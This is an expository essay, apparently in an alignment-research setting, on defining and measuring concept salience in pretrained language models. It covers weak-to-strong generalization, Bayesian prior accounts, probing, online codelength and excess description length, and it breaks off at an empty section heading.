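# Measuring how salient a concept is inside a pretrained language model

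## What salience means and why researchers want to measure it

A concept's salience is how easily people can elicit it from a language model that already represents it, compared with other concepts in the same model. Researchers have not agreed on a more exact definition. They care about salience because many of them suspect it determines whether a model can still learn well from flawed labels. Those may be the only labels people can provide once models do work that people cannot reliably check.

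The models studied here are base models, meaning language models that have gone through pretraining, where they learn to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents, but have not yet been trained to act as assistants. To predict text well, a model has to track many things that nobody labelled for it, such as whether a reviewer liked a film or whether a sum is correct. Much of this information is present in the model's activations, the vectors of numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Researchers often look for it with a linear probe. They leave the model unchanged, run labelled texts through it, and train a simple classifier on the activations. If the classifier then sorts new texts correctly, the activations carry the information. This doesn't show that the model will use the information when someone wants it to. Getting a model to use something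 it already represents, rather than teaching it something new, is called elicitation.

Eliciting an ability a model already has can look the same as teaching it a new one. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that a model may get the same score before training whether an ability is latent or absent. The difference is how much information the training examples have to supply. In their illustration, "4", "a simple addition problem" and "2 × 2" are all correct responses, in some sense, to "What is 2 + 2?", so a single example may be enough to show which kind of response the task requires. If eight rules are equally likely beforehand and an example fits only one of them, it removes three bits of uncertainty about the rule (log₂ 8), even though a yes-or-no label has at most one bit of entropy. Teaching arithmetic to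 a model that lacked it would take far more information.

### The weak-to-strong experiment

Elicitation usually relies on labels from people, and people make mistakes. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) note in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that models trained on human labels can learn to imitate human errors, and that this may get worse in domains where human feedback is less reliable. Weak labels are labels that are partly wrong because they come from a supervisor less capable than the model being trained.

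The current interest in salience goes back to an OpenAI experiment on training a large model with weak labels. Nobody had a superhuman model to supervise in 2023, so in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) used a small base model in place of the human supervisor. They fine-tuned this model on gold labels, meaning labels taken as correct, and used its predictions on new examples as the weak labels. They then fine-tuned one copy of a much larger base model, the student, on the weak labels and another copy on gold labels. The second copy gave a ceiling, which is roughly how well the large model can do with correct supervision. They scored all three models against gold labels on held-out examples.

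To express how far the student gets, they used the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 70%, the student 80% and the ceiling 90%, the student has made up 10 of the 20 missing points, and PGR is 50%. A student that copied its supervisor perfectly, errors included, would fit its training labels perfectly but have a PGR of zero. To do better, it must avoid learning some of the errors in those labels. PGR also requires a gap between the supervisor's score and the ceiling, because it divides by that gap. When EleutherAI, a research group that works with open models, repeated the experiment, it dropped four datasets because supervisor, student and ceiling all scored almost perfectly on them.

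Students learn some of their supervisors' mistakes, but Burns and colleagues found that they still beat their supervisors in nearly every pairing tried, using base models from the GPT-4 family that spanned seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute. The size of the gain varied widely. On language classification tasks, GPT-4 with a GPT-2-level supervisor typically recovered about half the gap. On reward modelling, which means predicting which of several chatbot replies people prefer, students usually recovered about a tenth. EleutherAI used a supervisor with half a billion parameters and a student with eight billion, and the student recovered at least some of the gap on all 21 datasets where this was possible. The effect is real and fairly general, but its variation in size needs explaining.

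Burns and colleagues suggested that labels from a weak supervisor should work when the task or concept is already "salient" to the strong model. The labels then only have to indicate which concept is intended, and they can do that even if some are wrong. EleutherAI adds that the supervisor's imperfect heuristics may be *less* salient to the strong model than the task itself. The intended concept's salience therefore matters relative to that of anything else that could explain the labels, especially the supervisor's own pattern of errors, which explains them best.

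It also shows how the result could fail to carry over to human supervisors. Pretraining text contains few of a small model's errors but a lot of human opinion and human error. Burns and colleagues warn that future models will probably have salient representations of human behaviour, in which case human labels could match "what a person would say" as well as they match the truth.

After running some first experiments on salience, with prompting and linear probes among other methods, they listed "What is a good definition of 'salience'?" as an open question, and it remains open. Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that weak supervision can single out the right direction in a two-layer network when pretraining has already narrowed the search to a small subspace. This is progress on the mechanism, but their experiments use synthetic data, and the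 proof does not provide a way to measure salience in an actual language model.

Researchers also use salience to explain their results. Canavan and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B, an open base model, political statements that each had a label for factual accuracy and an unrelated label for political leaning. They tried a range of methods that use no labels, or only labels from an easier task. Most of the methods sorted the statements by political leaning even when the prompt was about accuracy, which Canavan and colleagues attribute to political leaning being the more salient feature. This explanation is plausible, but it needs separate evidence that political leaning was more salient. If the only evidence is that the methods found it, the explanation is circular. More encouraging results also depend on knowing which features are salient. In *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*,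 Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) caution that their test datasets contain no prevalent feature more salient than the correct answer, and a reader with a new dataset would need a way to check whether the same is true of it.

### Three things the word covers

Part of the trouble is that people use "salient" for at least three different properties of a concept.

A concept is salient in the weakest sense if it is decodable, meaning that a classifier trained on enough labels can read it off the activations. Decodability alone is weak evidence of salience. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, observe that such a classifier, called a probe, can be about as accurate on labels assigned to words at random as on real grammatical categories, because with enough data it can learn the random assignment.

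A stronger property is being extractable, which means that a classifier can learn to detect the concept from little data. In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) compare detecting whether the word "dog" occurs in a sentence with detecting whether "dog" occurs as the subject of "run". A classifier might eventually do both with high accuracy, but it will no doubt learn the first from less data.

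The strongest property is dominance, which means that the trained or prompted model follows the concept when several concepts fit the labels equally well. A concept must be decodable to be dominant. *Learning Which Features Matter* (Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) notes that comparing a model's preference between two features only makes sense if the model represents both. But decodability is far from a guarantee of dominance. Lovering and colleagues begin with an example from BERT, an early pretrained model. Probes could recover who did what to whom from its activations with over 90% accuracy, yet after fine-tuning it would treat "the lawyer followed the judge" as implying "the judge followed the lawyer", apparently because the words were the same.

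Suppose that in a set of film reviews, every favourable one is short and labelled 1, and every unfavourable one is long and labelled 0. The labels could stand for either sentiment or length. Suppose also that a probe trained on ten thousand labels can read off either property almost perfectly, so both are decodable, but that it needs only fifty labels for length and two hundred for sentiment, so length is more extractable. These numbers are invented, but the ordering is plausible because length is a very simple property of a text. Even so, a model shown these ambiguous reviews would not necessarily sort new ones by length. When people sort reviews, they nearly always do it by sentiment, and a model pretrained on what people write may well do the same.

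This happens in at least one case. Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, gave the base version of GPT-3 prompts of this kind, each with 16 labelled film and restaurant reviews in which the labels fitted both sentiment and length. They then tested it on reviews where the two disagreed, such as long favourable ones, and GPT-3 followed sentiment in 98.4% of cases. When they replaced half of the examples with ones whose labels fitted length and contradicted sentiment, GPT-3 followed length 64.8% of the time. The model could therefore use length, but length had almost no influence until some of the labels contradicted sentiment. When the competing property was instead whether the review concerned a film or a restaurant, the same model followed sentiment only 56.1% of the time, so it makes little sense to ask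 how dominant sentiment is without naming the property it competes with.

The conjecture about weak labels seems to need a strong form of dominance. In the review example, the two concepts fit the labels equally well. Weak labels fit the supervisor's own rule exactly and the true concept only in part, so the model has to favor the true concept even though it fits the labels somewhat less well. Extractability might be a good proxy for this, but that needs to be tested, and the review example gives some reason for doubt.

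### Four measures and what to ask of them

Researchers have proposed, or could readily adapt, four ways to measure salience. The first is to count how many labels a probe or a light fine-tune needs to learn the concept. The second is to describe the concept in a prompt, perhaps with a few examples, and test how accurately the base model applies it. The third is to run a method that searches for a labelling of the data without using any outside labels, and check whether the labelling it finds matches the concept. The fourth is to train a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as sums of a few items from a large learned dictionary, and check how prominent the items matching the concept are.

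These methods may not measure the same thing. Counting labels measures extractability. A search without labels comes closer to measuring dominance, since only the data and the model steer it. Anthropic notes, for example, that its label-free method cannot discover that someone happens to prefer poems about the sun. A base model presumably represents whether a poem is about the sun, and a handful of labels might well be enough to bring out the preference, but without any labels nothing distinguishes it from the many other ways to sort poems. Prompting is different again, because it depends on whether the concept is easy to describe in words.

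Label counts require choosing an accuracy at which to stop counting, and several researchers use codelength instead. Codelength is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that a predictor gives to the labels, so a label predicted at 50% adds one bit and a label predicted at 99% adds about a seventieth of a bit. If the predictor learns as it goes, its total codelength stays low only if it starts predicting well early, so the total reflects both how well it eventually predicts and how much data it needed to reach that level.

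A measure of salience that could test the conjecture must be computable from the base model and the data before any weak training. Otherwise it describes the outcome and cannot forecast it. It must also predict that outcome, which here means PGR or something like it. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) is a loose precedent. It studies how quickly a fine-tuned model learns the identifiers that a medical ontology assigns to its terms. The strongest predictor of fast learning was latent knowledge, meaning information already in the pretrained model that its single most likely answer did not reliably show. This is encouraging for the general approach, but the study concerns individual facts, and learning a fact differs from choosing among concepts when some of the labels are wrong.

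A salience measure must do more than restate task difficulty, which is the easiest condition to overlook. Suppose researchers compare measures on twenty tasks ranging from easy sentiment classification to hard mathematics. On the easy tasks, but not the hard ones, probes will need few labels, prompts will work, and students will score well. Every measure will then correlate with the student's accuracy, but the correlation will be almost no evidence that it tracks salience. PGR helps because it accounts for the ceiling, but easy tasks could still differ from hard ones in other ways. A better test is to compare several concepts that apply to the same texts and have similar ceilings, and check whether the measure picks out the ones that weak labels recover.

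The same care applies when comparing the salience of safety traits and capability traits. People want to elicit both safety traits, which concern how a model should behave (such as honesty or harmlessness), and capability traits, which concern doing a task well (such as getting the mathematics right or writing code that runs). If safety traits turned out to be more salient, flawed human labels might be good enough for the properties where errors are most worrying.

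Two early results bear on this, and they suggest different answers. Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, trained a version of the Claude 4 Sonnet assistant with a label-free method. It scored about the same on average as a counterpart trained on human labels, but higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code. This seems to suggest that safety traits are relatively salient. But in the experiments of Burns and colleagues, weak labels did worst on reward modelling, the closest of their three settings to judging how an assistant should behave. Neither result separates honesty or harmlessness from the other qualities that lead people to approve of a reply or a reward model to score it highly. Ranking the traits would require measuring each one separately in the same base model.

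## Theory: salience as a prior over concepts

EleutherAI applied Bayes' rule to weak-to-strong training, comparing the truth with the supervisor's imperfect rule as explanations of the weak labels. The labels favour the supervisor's rule, but the student may have a strong prior for the truth, meaning that it assigned the truth a much higher probability than the supervisor's rule before any labels came in. On this reading, a concept's salience is its prior probability.

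### How many labels a prior can withstand

Suppose there are only two possible explanations of the labels. Either they follow the truth with some errors, or they follow the supervisor's heuristic with some errors. In logarithms, Bayes' rule then becomes a sum:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + number of labels × average evidence per label

The odds are the probability of the truth divided by the probability of the heuristic. The evidence in a label is the logarithm of the label's probability under the truth divided by its probability under the heuristic. If the labels fit the heuristic better, the evidence is negative on average, and each new label tends to lower the odds.

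Take an invented supervisor whose labels match the truth 80% of the time and its own heuristic 95% of the time. Give each explanation the error rate that suits it best, which is 20% for the truth and 5% for the heuristic. The average log probability of a label is then

- under the truth: 0.80 ln 0.80 + 0.20 ln 0.20 ≈ −0.50
- under the heuristic: 0.95 ln 0.95 + 0.05 ln 0.05 ≈ −0.20

So the heuristic gains about 0.30 nats per label. (A nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.) If the truth starts a million times more probable than the heuristic, its lead is ln 1,000,000 ≈ 13.8 nats, which about 46 labels would cancel.

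The number of weak labels a prior can withstand grows only with the logarithm of its odds. At the invented rates, prior odds of a trillion to one in favor of the truth last for 92 labels. Real students can withstand many more. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), well-pretrained students trained on 4,000 weak labels still beat their supervisors. At the invented rates, that many labels would carry about 1,200 nats of evidence against the truth, and outweighing them would take prior odds of roughly 10^524 to one.

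Perhaps the prior really is that lopsided. The 1,200 nats are about 1,740 bits, or 218 bytes, and describing the errors of a network with half a billion parameters could easily take more than that. A student that doesn't already represent the pattern could reasonably start with a prior this small. This makes the worry about human labels more concrete. If a student already represents what people would say, picking out that concept takes very few bits, and a few dozen labels might be enough to make the student switch to it. Still, a realistic model needs more than two explanations, because a student could learn the heuristic one part at a time, such as a tendency to call long reviews favourable, and each part would need much less evidence.

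The formula also assumes the supervisor's errors are independent, which is probably wrong. A supervisor that misreads one sarcastic review will tend to misread others, so a second such error is not very surprising. If labels came in groups of ten near-copies, 460 labels might carry no more evidence than 46 independent ones.

Training also doesn't compute a posterior. Training on the same label twice adds no evidence under Bayes' rule, but it moves the student's weights further towards that label. Burns and colleagues found that, in some cases, the student's accuracy on gold labels starts to fall before training ends, as it fits the supervisor's errors. EleutherAI stopped training its students early. A student whose training stops before it has fitted its labels hasn't used all the evidence in them, so its apparent resistance depends partly on when training stopped. This makes it hard to infer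 the prior from the result of weak training.

### In-context learning as inference

A model can also learn from labelled examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. The Bayesian account is easier to test on this in-context learning because there is no training procedure to account for. The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) credits the Bayesian account of in-context learning to *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021).

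In their example, the prompt gives Albert Einstein's nationality, then Mahatma Gandhi's, and then breaks off after "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 gives the highest probability to "Polish". Xie and colleagues argue that this ability comes from pretraining on documents that stay coherent over many sentences. To predict such text well, a model has to infer what kind of document it is dealing with. Biographies often go from a name to a nationality, so the examples in the prompt point to that pattern. The model's prediction is then an average over all the concepts it knows:

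P(output | prompt) = Σ P(output | concept, prompt) × P(concept | prompt)

After n examples, the weight of a wrong concept relative to the right one is proportional to its prior times e^(n·r), where r is the average log-likelihood ratio per example. This is the earlier formula without the logarithm. Xie and colleagues prove that if the concepts are distinguishable enough, r settles below zero for every wrong concept, so its relative weight shrinks toward zero. To be distinguishable enough, the concepts' predictions must differ by more than the error that arises because a prompt, unlike an ordinary document, strings unrelated examples together. Under this condition, the model can infer any concept with a nonzero prior if it sees enough examples, and salience only affects how many it needs.

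The proof assumes that each pretraining document comes from a hidden Markov model, a random process that moves between unobserved states, and that the language model has learned the resulting distribution exactly. Xie and colleagues built a small synthetic dataset generated this way, called GINC, and found that networks trained on it learn in context. Larger networks did better even at the same pretraining loss, which the theory doesn't explain.

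If the account is roughly right, one can estimate the prior from the curve of a model's performance against the number of examples. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) fitted such curves in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, with separate terms for the prior, for how much the model learns from each example, and for how well it performs the task once it has identified which task it is. They tested the method on GINC data in which five concepts were equally common, and the fitted priors were noisy but roughly equal, as they should be. This check is valuable because nobody knows the true priors of a real model.

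Arora and colleagues then tested real models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters. The assistant version of Llama 3.1 8B had lower priors for harmful behaviours than the base version, but both versions adopted those behaviours when given enough examples. A prior measured in an assistant may therefore be a poor estimate of the base model's prior. These results don't prove that language models are Bayesian, and they don't claim otherwise. An ordinary logistic curve fitted the real models slightly better than the Bayesian curve, with an average error of 16.0% against 16.3%.

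Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, fitted a formula even closer to the one above:

log odds = b + γN^(1−α) + a·m

Here b is the log prior odds and N is the number of examples. The last term represents steering, which adds a vector for the concept to the model's activations with strength m. Steering shifts the log odds by the same amount whatever the prompt, just as a change of prior would. Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula mainly on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using prompts with up to 128 answers in the style of personas such as a psychopath or a moral nihilist. It predicted the model's answer probabilities at steering strengths not used to fit it, with an average correlation of 0.98.

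The exponent 1 − α is below one, so evidence grows more slowly than the number of examples. This could explain much of the students' resistance. If α were 0.5 in the worked example and the first label still carried 0.30 nats, overcoming the million-to-one prior would take about 2,100 labels instead of 46. But this is a guess about fine-tuning based on results about prompts. The persona experiments also used only examples that fitted the target concept, so they don't show how evidence adds up when some labels are wrong.

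With no examples and no steering, the other two terms are zero and b is the log odds of the model's answer to the question alone. This prior is close to something people already measure by prompting. The curve also includes γ, the rate at which examples change the model's answers. Two concepts with the same prior can need different numbers of examples because one has a lower γ, so counting the examples needed would not separate the effect of the prior from that of γ.

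### Three theories of weak-to-strong learning

In the worked example, more weak labels always help the heuristic eventually. Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2024) reach a different conclusion in *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* because their student has a different set of hypotheses. They treat a strong model as a mixture of concepts, each with a prior weight, and alignment as shifting all the weight to one concept. The concepts are linear functions from inputs to outputs, all orthogonal to one another. A biased supervisor's function overlaps only with the right concept.

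One of their concepts is talking like a pirate. When they asked the small model Falcon-7B who played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*, it answered as a pirate but named John Wayne. Their method, called refinement, puts the small model's answers in a strong model's prompt as examples and has the strong model write new ones. GPT-3.5, the strong model, answered in the pirate style and correctly named Paul Newman. Finally, they fine-tune the strong model on these refined answers.

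They prove that the error due to each wrong concept is at most proportional to

(prior of the wrong concept / prior of the right concept) × e^(−nc)

where n is the number of weak examples in the prompt and c is how informative each one is. Prior odds and evidence per label appear again, but now every weak example helps the right concept, because the supervisor's error pattern isn't one of the concepts in the mixture. A worse supervisor only slows things down. In the bound, c depends on the square of the overlap between the supervisor and the truth, so halving the overlap means using four times as many examples.

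In the same framework, fine-tuning directly on a biased supervisor's labels does much worse, and some error remains however many labels there are. The student in this case is a linear regression that can take any coefficients, including the supervisor's, so it can represent the supervisor's errors, unlike the student in the other result. A real network can also represent them, at least after enough training, and I expect its behaviour to fall somewhere between the two results.

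Their experiments used GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o-mini as the strong models. With Llama 2 7B as supervisor, GPT-4o-mini trained on refined pirate answers scored 7.3 out of 10 for content and 8.0 for style on 100 questions. Training through a chain of increasingly strong models, which Burns and colleagues had proposed, gave 3.8 for content and 8.4 for style. The strong model learned the style from the weak answers in both cases, but refinement kept out far more of their errors. Refinement also improved GPT-3.5-Turbo's mathematics, which direct training on weak answers often made worse, but GPT-4o-mini gained little. Both strong models were already assistants, so these results are weak evidence of how salient the concepts are in a base model.

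Salience in this theory is the prior weight of the right concept. It can't be observed directly, because the mixture is hidden inside the model, but researchers could in principle estimate it from few-shot curves like those of Arora and colleagues. In a follow-up, *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025) are less optimistic about refinement. The strong model sometimes infers the wrong concept from the weak examples, and the refined labels then reflect that mistake. An idealized statistical procedure can remove the remaining error, but they warn that it may not be practical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning.

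Yao and colleagues model salience as the angle between two directions. Their inputs are random vectors that vary more along one direction, which stands for the main concept that pretraining finds. The truth depends on a second direction, and the smaller the angle between the two, the more salient the truth is. Pretraining gives the student the first direction, and fine-tuning on weak labels then shifts the student's direction from there.

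For concepts with no simple trend to follow, they show that a student with a random starting direction learns essentially nothing if the number of labels grows only in proportion to the number of dimensions, even if the labels are gold. If the student starts close enough to the truth, training pulls it closer until the supervisor's bias stops further progress. For the three kinds of network they worked out, the proof guarantees this only if the student starts within 0.6 to 6.1 degrees of the truth, although in simulations this held up to about 50 degrees. The theorem limits only the student's distance from the truth, so it guarantees that the student beats its supervisor only if the supervisor is further from the truth than that limit.

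To test whether real models behave like this, Yao and colleagues ran weak-to-strong training on 154 pretraining checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, both open models. Supervisors of about a billion parameters trained the students to judge which replies were more helpful or more harmless. Students from the earliest checkpoints failed to beat their supervisors, but later ones succeeded, and performance eventually levelled off.

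The angle can't be measured in a language model, so the paper used the accuracy of a linear probe as a stand-in. Over the first 50 checkpoints, probe accuracy explained between 44% and 90% of the variation in student accuracy, depending on the model and task. Pretraining loss explained between 26% and 45%, and did about as well as the probe in one of the four comparisons. These results are encouraging but limited evidence. The students were linear heads on frozen models, so they were nearly the same kind of classifier as the probes. Most things about a model also improve early in pretraining, so a correlation across checkpoints doesn't show that probe accuracy can predict which of two concepts weak labels will recover in a finished model.

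In the two-layer networks of Awano and Suzuki, pretraining narrows the search for the right direction from d dimensions to a subspace of s dimensions. The student generates its own inputs, nearly all of them inside this subspace, and the supervisor scores them. The number of labels the student needs then grows roughly as s^1.5 and doesn't depend on d. In a simulation with d = 1,024 and s = 128, the target neurons that started well placed came close to the right direction within 10,000 steps, and neurons for a second task kept their own directions. Ordinary fine-tuning on correct labels hadn't converged after 20 million steps, and it had pulled the second task's neurons towards the first task.

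However, the theorem requires a supervisor that is already quite accurate, and it guarantees only that the student's error will be about as low as the supervisor's. Awano and Suzuki count the student as stronger because it learns the target task while keeping its other abilities. The theorem therefore explains how elicitation can require few resources, but not how a student gets a PGR above zero on the target task.

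Salience here can mean either how small the subspace is or how much of what the student generates falls inside it. Awano and Suzuki use the second quantity to interpret Burns and colleagues' finding that training a strong model on unlabelled text about a task makes later training on weak labels work better. Researchers could roughly estimate this second quantity by sampling text from a base model and checking how much of it is about the task. The size of the subspace is harder to estimate because researchers would first have to find the subspace, usually by training a probe on labelled examples.

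## Counting the labels that a probe or a light fine-tune needs

If a concept's salience is something like its prior probability, a classifier should need few labels to learn a salient concept. Researchers can check this by training a classifier on more and more labels and recording how quickly it improves. A linear probe takes the least compute of the classifiers suited to this test.

The probe's input is a vector h, the activations at one layer of the language model, often those at the last token of a text. The probe consists of a weight vector w and a number b, and it gives label 1 the probability

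P(label = 1) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Training adjusts w and b to make the correct labels as probable as possible, usually with a penalty on large weights. Because the language model does not change, a researcher can compute the activations once and then train hundreds of probes on them with little additional compute.

### Why final accuracy is a poor measure

The obvious score is the probe's accuracy after training on all the available labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a check on this score in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They started with part-of-speech tagging, which labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stays the same wherever the word occurs, so "dog" might be tagged as a preposition in every sentence. A language model's knowledge of grammar doesn't help predict these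 tags, so a probe has to memorize the tag for each word.

Voita and Titov ran this check on ELMo, an early pretrained model, with 45 tags and about 950,000 labelled words. On ELMo's lowest layer, which represents each word without its context, the probe reached 93.7% on the real tags and 96.3% on the random ones. One layer up, it did better on the real tags, at 97.5% against 91.9%, but anyone who saw only the 91.9% would probably conclude that ELMo represents the random tags. Pretraining also made little difference to accuracy. In another experiment, they replaced all of ELMo's weights above the lowest layer with random ones, and a probe still tagged 95.7% of words correctly, compared with 97.8% for the trained model.

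Hewitt and Liang's own remedy was to choose the probe with the largest gap between its accuracy on the real task and on the control task. This requires a control task for every concept and a search over probes. It also did little to separate ELMo's two upper layers, which still scored 97.3% and 97.0%.

The memorization that control tasks reveal is probably a smaller worry for concepts such as sentiment or truth. The probes in these experiments had two hidden layers of 1,000 units each, so they could memorize far more than a linear probe can. They could also predict the random tags in new sentences because the same words appeared again. If a researcher gives each whole text a random label, memorizing the labels doesn't help with new texts, and accuracy on them stays at 50%. Final accuracy still doesn't show how many labels a probe needed, and two real concepts can both reach 95% even though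 one took a hundred times as many labels as the other.

### Online coding

Voita and Titov's remedy is to score the whole learning curve with codelength. Their explanation uses two people, Alice and Bob. Both have the activations for every text, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. With online coding, she does it like this:

1. Alice and Bob agree on a type of probe, a training procedure, a random seed and a series of cut-off points t₁ < t₂ < … < t_S, where t_S is the total number of labels, n.
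2. Alice sends the first t₁ labels uncompressed. With K possible labels, each costs log₂ K bits.
3. Both train the same probe on those labels.
4. Alice uses the probe's probabilities to encode the labels up to t₂. A label to which the probe gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits.
5. Both train a new probe on everything sent so far, and they continue until Bob has all the labels.

The total is

codelength = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ P(labels t_i + 1 to t_(i+1) | activations, probe trained on the first t_i labels)

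where the sum runs over i from 1 to S − 1. Alice never sends the probe's weights, because Bob can train an identical probe himself. She pays for the probe indirectly, through the extra bits that early labels cost while it still predicts badly. Nobody actually sends anything, of course. Voita and Titov used eleven cut-offs, each about twice the last, so they had to train ten probes and add up their losses on the labels that came next.

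Take two invented yes-or-no concepts with 8,192 labels each, half of them "yes", and cut-offs at 16, 32, 64 and so on. Probes for both concepts end at 90% accuracy. For the fast concept, the probe gets there after 16 labels. For the slow one, it is at chance until it has seen 4,096 labels and then jumps to 90%. Assume that a probe with 90% accuracy also gives its answers 90% probability. Each label then costs, on average,

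−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.469 bits

Encoding the fast concept's labels takes 16 bits for the first block and 8,176 × 0.469 ≈ 3,834 bits for the rest, for a total of about 3,850. The slow concept's labels need 4,096 bits for the first half and 4,096 × 0.469 ≈ 1,921 for the second, for a total of about 6,017. That is about 56% more bits, even though final accuracy is the same for both concepts.

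The sudden jump in accuracy isn't realistic. If the slow concept's probe instead gains five percentage points each time the number of labels doubles, it still needs 4,096 labels to reach 90%, but the codelength drops to about 4,796 bits. Counting the labels needed for 90% gives the same result for the gradual probe and the sudden one, although the gradual one is clearly more useful with a few hundred labels.

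On ELMo's lowest layer, where the probe had been more accurate on the random tags, the code for the real tags took 173 kilobits and the code for the random tags took 302. One layer up, the codes took 96 and 515 kilobits. Voita and Titov repeated the lowest-layer comparison with ten different probe settings. The probe was more accurate on the random tags in eight of them, but the real tags had the shorter code in all ten.

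They also measured codelength by adding the bits needed to describe the probe's weights to the bits needed to describe the labels given those weights. Training the probe to minimize this total removes units it doesn't need. On the language model's lowest layer, the trained probe kept 33 and 49 units in its two hidden layers for the real tags, and 214 and 137 for the random ones. The two methods gave similar codelengths, which suggests that, at least for these tasks, the labels a probe can learn from little data are also the ones it can predict with a simple rule.

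### Surplus bits and the prior

Most of the fast concept's 3,850 bits come from the probe's remaining errors rather than from learning. A probe that was 90% accurate from the start would still need 3,842 bits, because 10% of its predictions are wrong. These errors add bits as the dataset grows, so the ranking of two concepts can also depend on the number of labels. Suppose a third concept reaches 80% accuracy after 16 labels and never improves. With 8,192 labels, its codelength is about 5,919 bits, slightly shorter than the slow concept's 6,017. With 16,384 labels, the slow concept has the shorter codelength, at 9,859 bits against 11,833.

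Whitney, Song and colleagues (2021) dealt with this in *Evaluating Representations by the Complexity of Learning Low-Loss Predictors*. Their measure is surplus description length, which in the notation of Donoway and colleagues is

SDL = codelength − n × L*

where L* is the lowest average loss that any predictor of the chosen type can reach. It counts only the bits spent on the way to good predictions. A related measure, sample complexity, is the number of labels needed to bring the loss below a chosen target.

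| Invented concept | Labels needed for 90% | Codelength (bits) | Surplus (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 16 | 3,850 | 8.5 |
| Slow, gradual | 4,096 | 4,796 | 954 |
| Slow, sudden | 4,096 | 6,017 | 2,175 |

Unlike the codelengths, these surpluses stay the same as the dataset grows, because each further label adds exactly L* to the codelength. The surpluses of the fast concept and the sudden one differ by a factor of 256, while the difference in their codelengths looked modest. The drawback is that L* is rarely known for real data.

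Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022) argue in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias* that probing should measure how strongly a representation predisposes a learner towards a task. They score this with the Bayesian evidence, which is the probability of all the labels averaged over the prior on the probe's weights. The evidence is the product of each label's probability given the labels before it, so its negative logarithm is the online codelength of an ideal learner that updates after each label.

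When an ideal learner of this kind chooses among a set of concepts, its surplus is on average at most log₂(1/prior), where the prior is the probability it gives the right concept before seeing any labels. For a prior of one in a thousand, that is about ten bits. This bound links surplus description length to salience, but the prior is the learner's, which may differ from the language model's. A linear probe starts with no information about which directions in the activations the language model uses for its concepts, so it can have a surplus of 2,175 bits on a concept that the language model itself would pick out immediately. Having the language model do the learning brings in more of its own prior.

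### Excess description length

Fine-tuning fits the online code naturally. The model predicts each label before it trains on it, and the first pass through the data gives the codelength. Donoway and colleagues define excess description length, or EDL, by subtracting the loss that the model ends up with:

EDL = Σ −log₂ P(label i | model trained on labels 1 to i − 1) − n × (final test loss)

Here n is again the number of labels, and the final test loss is the average number of bits it takes to encode a new label with the finished model. On a graph, EDL is the area between the training loss during the first pass and a flat line at the final test loss. Later passes can lower the flat line, but they add nothing to the codelength, because Bob already has the labels. Because EDL uses the final test loss in place of the unknown L*, researchers can compute it from ordinary training logs. EDL can't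 exceed the surplus description length, and equals it if training reaches the best possible loss.

A small EDL may mean that the model needed very little information to do the task, or that it learned nothing. In the sudden version of the slow concept, a run that stops after 2,048 labels has used 2,048 bits and still needs one bit for each new label, so its EDL is zero. Anyone using EDL to measure salience also has to check how much the model improved.

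Donoway and colleagues work through several toy models to show how EDL behaves. In the simplest, the labels are random and have no pattern that carries over from the training set to the test set. With k equally likely labels, each training label takes log₂ k bits to encode the first time the model sees it. Each test label takes the same number, so EDL is zero on average. The model may memorize the training set on later passes, but that doesn't help with new examples. EDL would be large for Hewitt and Liang's random tags, because each word keeps its tag in the test set and a model can learn the tags and reuse them.

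In another toy model, a learner must identify which of eight equally likely rules is correct. If each rule predicts a different answer, a single example identifies the rule. Encoding that example's answer takes three bits and later answers take none, so EDL is three bits. If the answers are only "yes" or "no" and each example splits the remaining rules evenly, the learner needs three examples at one bit each, and EDL is again three bits. For an ideal learner with a list of candidate concepts, EDL is the number of bits needed to identify one of them.

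EDL also depends on how often a rule helps prediction. A rule that saves one bit on 2% of inputs saves only 0.02 bits per example on average, so learning it adds little to EDL. One concept can therefore have a lower EDL than another simply because it rarely makes a difference in the test data.

When a model is taught a task with many separate parts, EDL per example can rise before it falls. Suppose the model has to learn 100 facts, one example is enough for each, and the examples arrive in random order. At first most test questions concern facts it hasn't seen, so each example does little to lower the test loss. EDL per example rises as the model sees more of the facts, peaks at around 179 examples, and then falls as more of the examples repeat known facts. When the model already has the ability, EDL per example should fall from the start. Donoway and colleagues use this difference to separate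 elicitation from teaching.

The format of the answers can distort the curve. If the labels read "The answer is 7", a model that would have written just "7" assigns the extra words low probability at first, then learns them within a few examples. This produces an early burst of EDL unrelated to arithmetic. Base models are especially prone to this because nobody has trained them to answer in a set format. The recommended fix is to score only the answer tokens or to show the model the format beforehand.

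### What the fine-tuning experiments found

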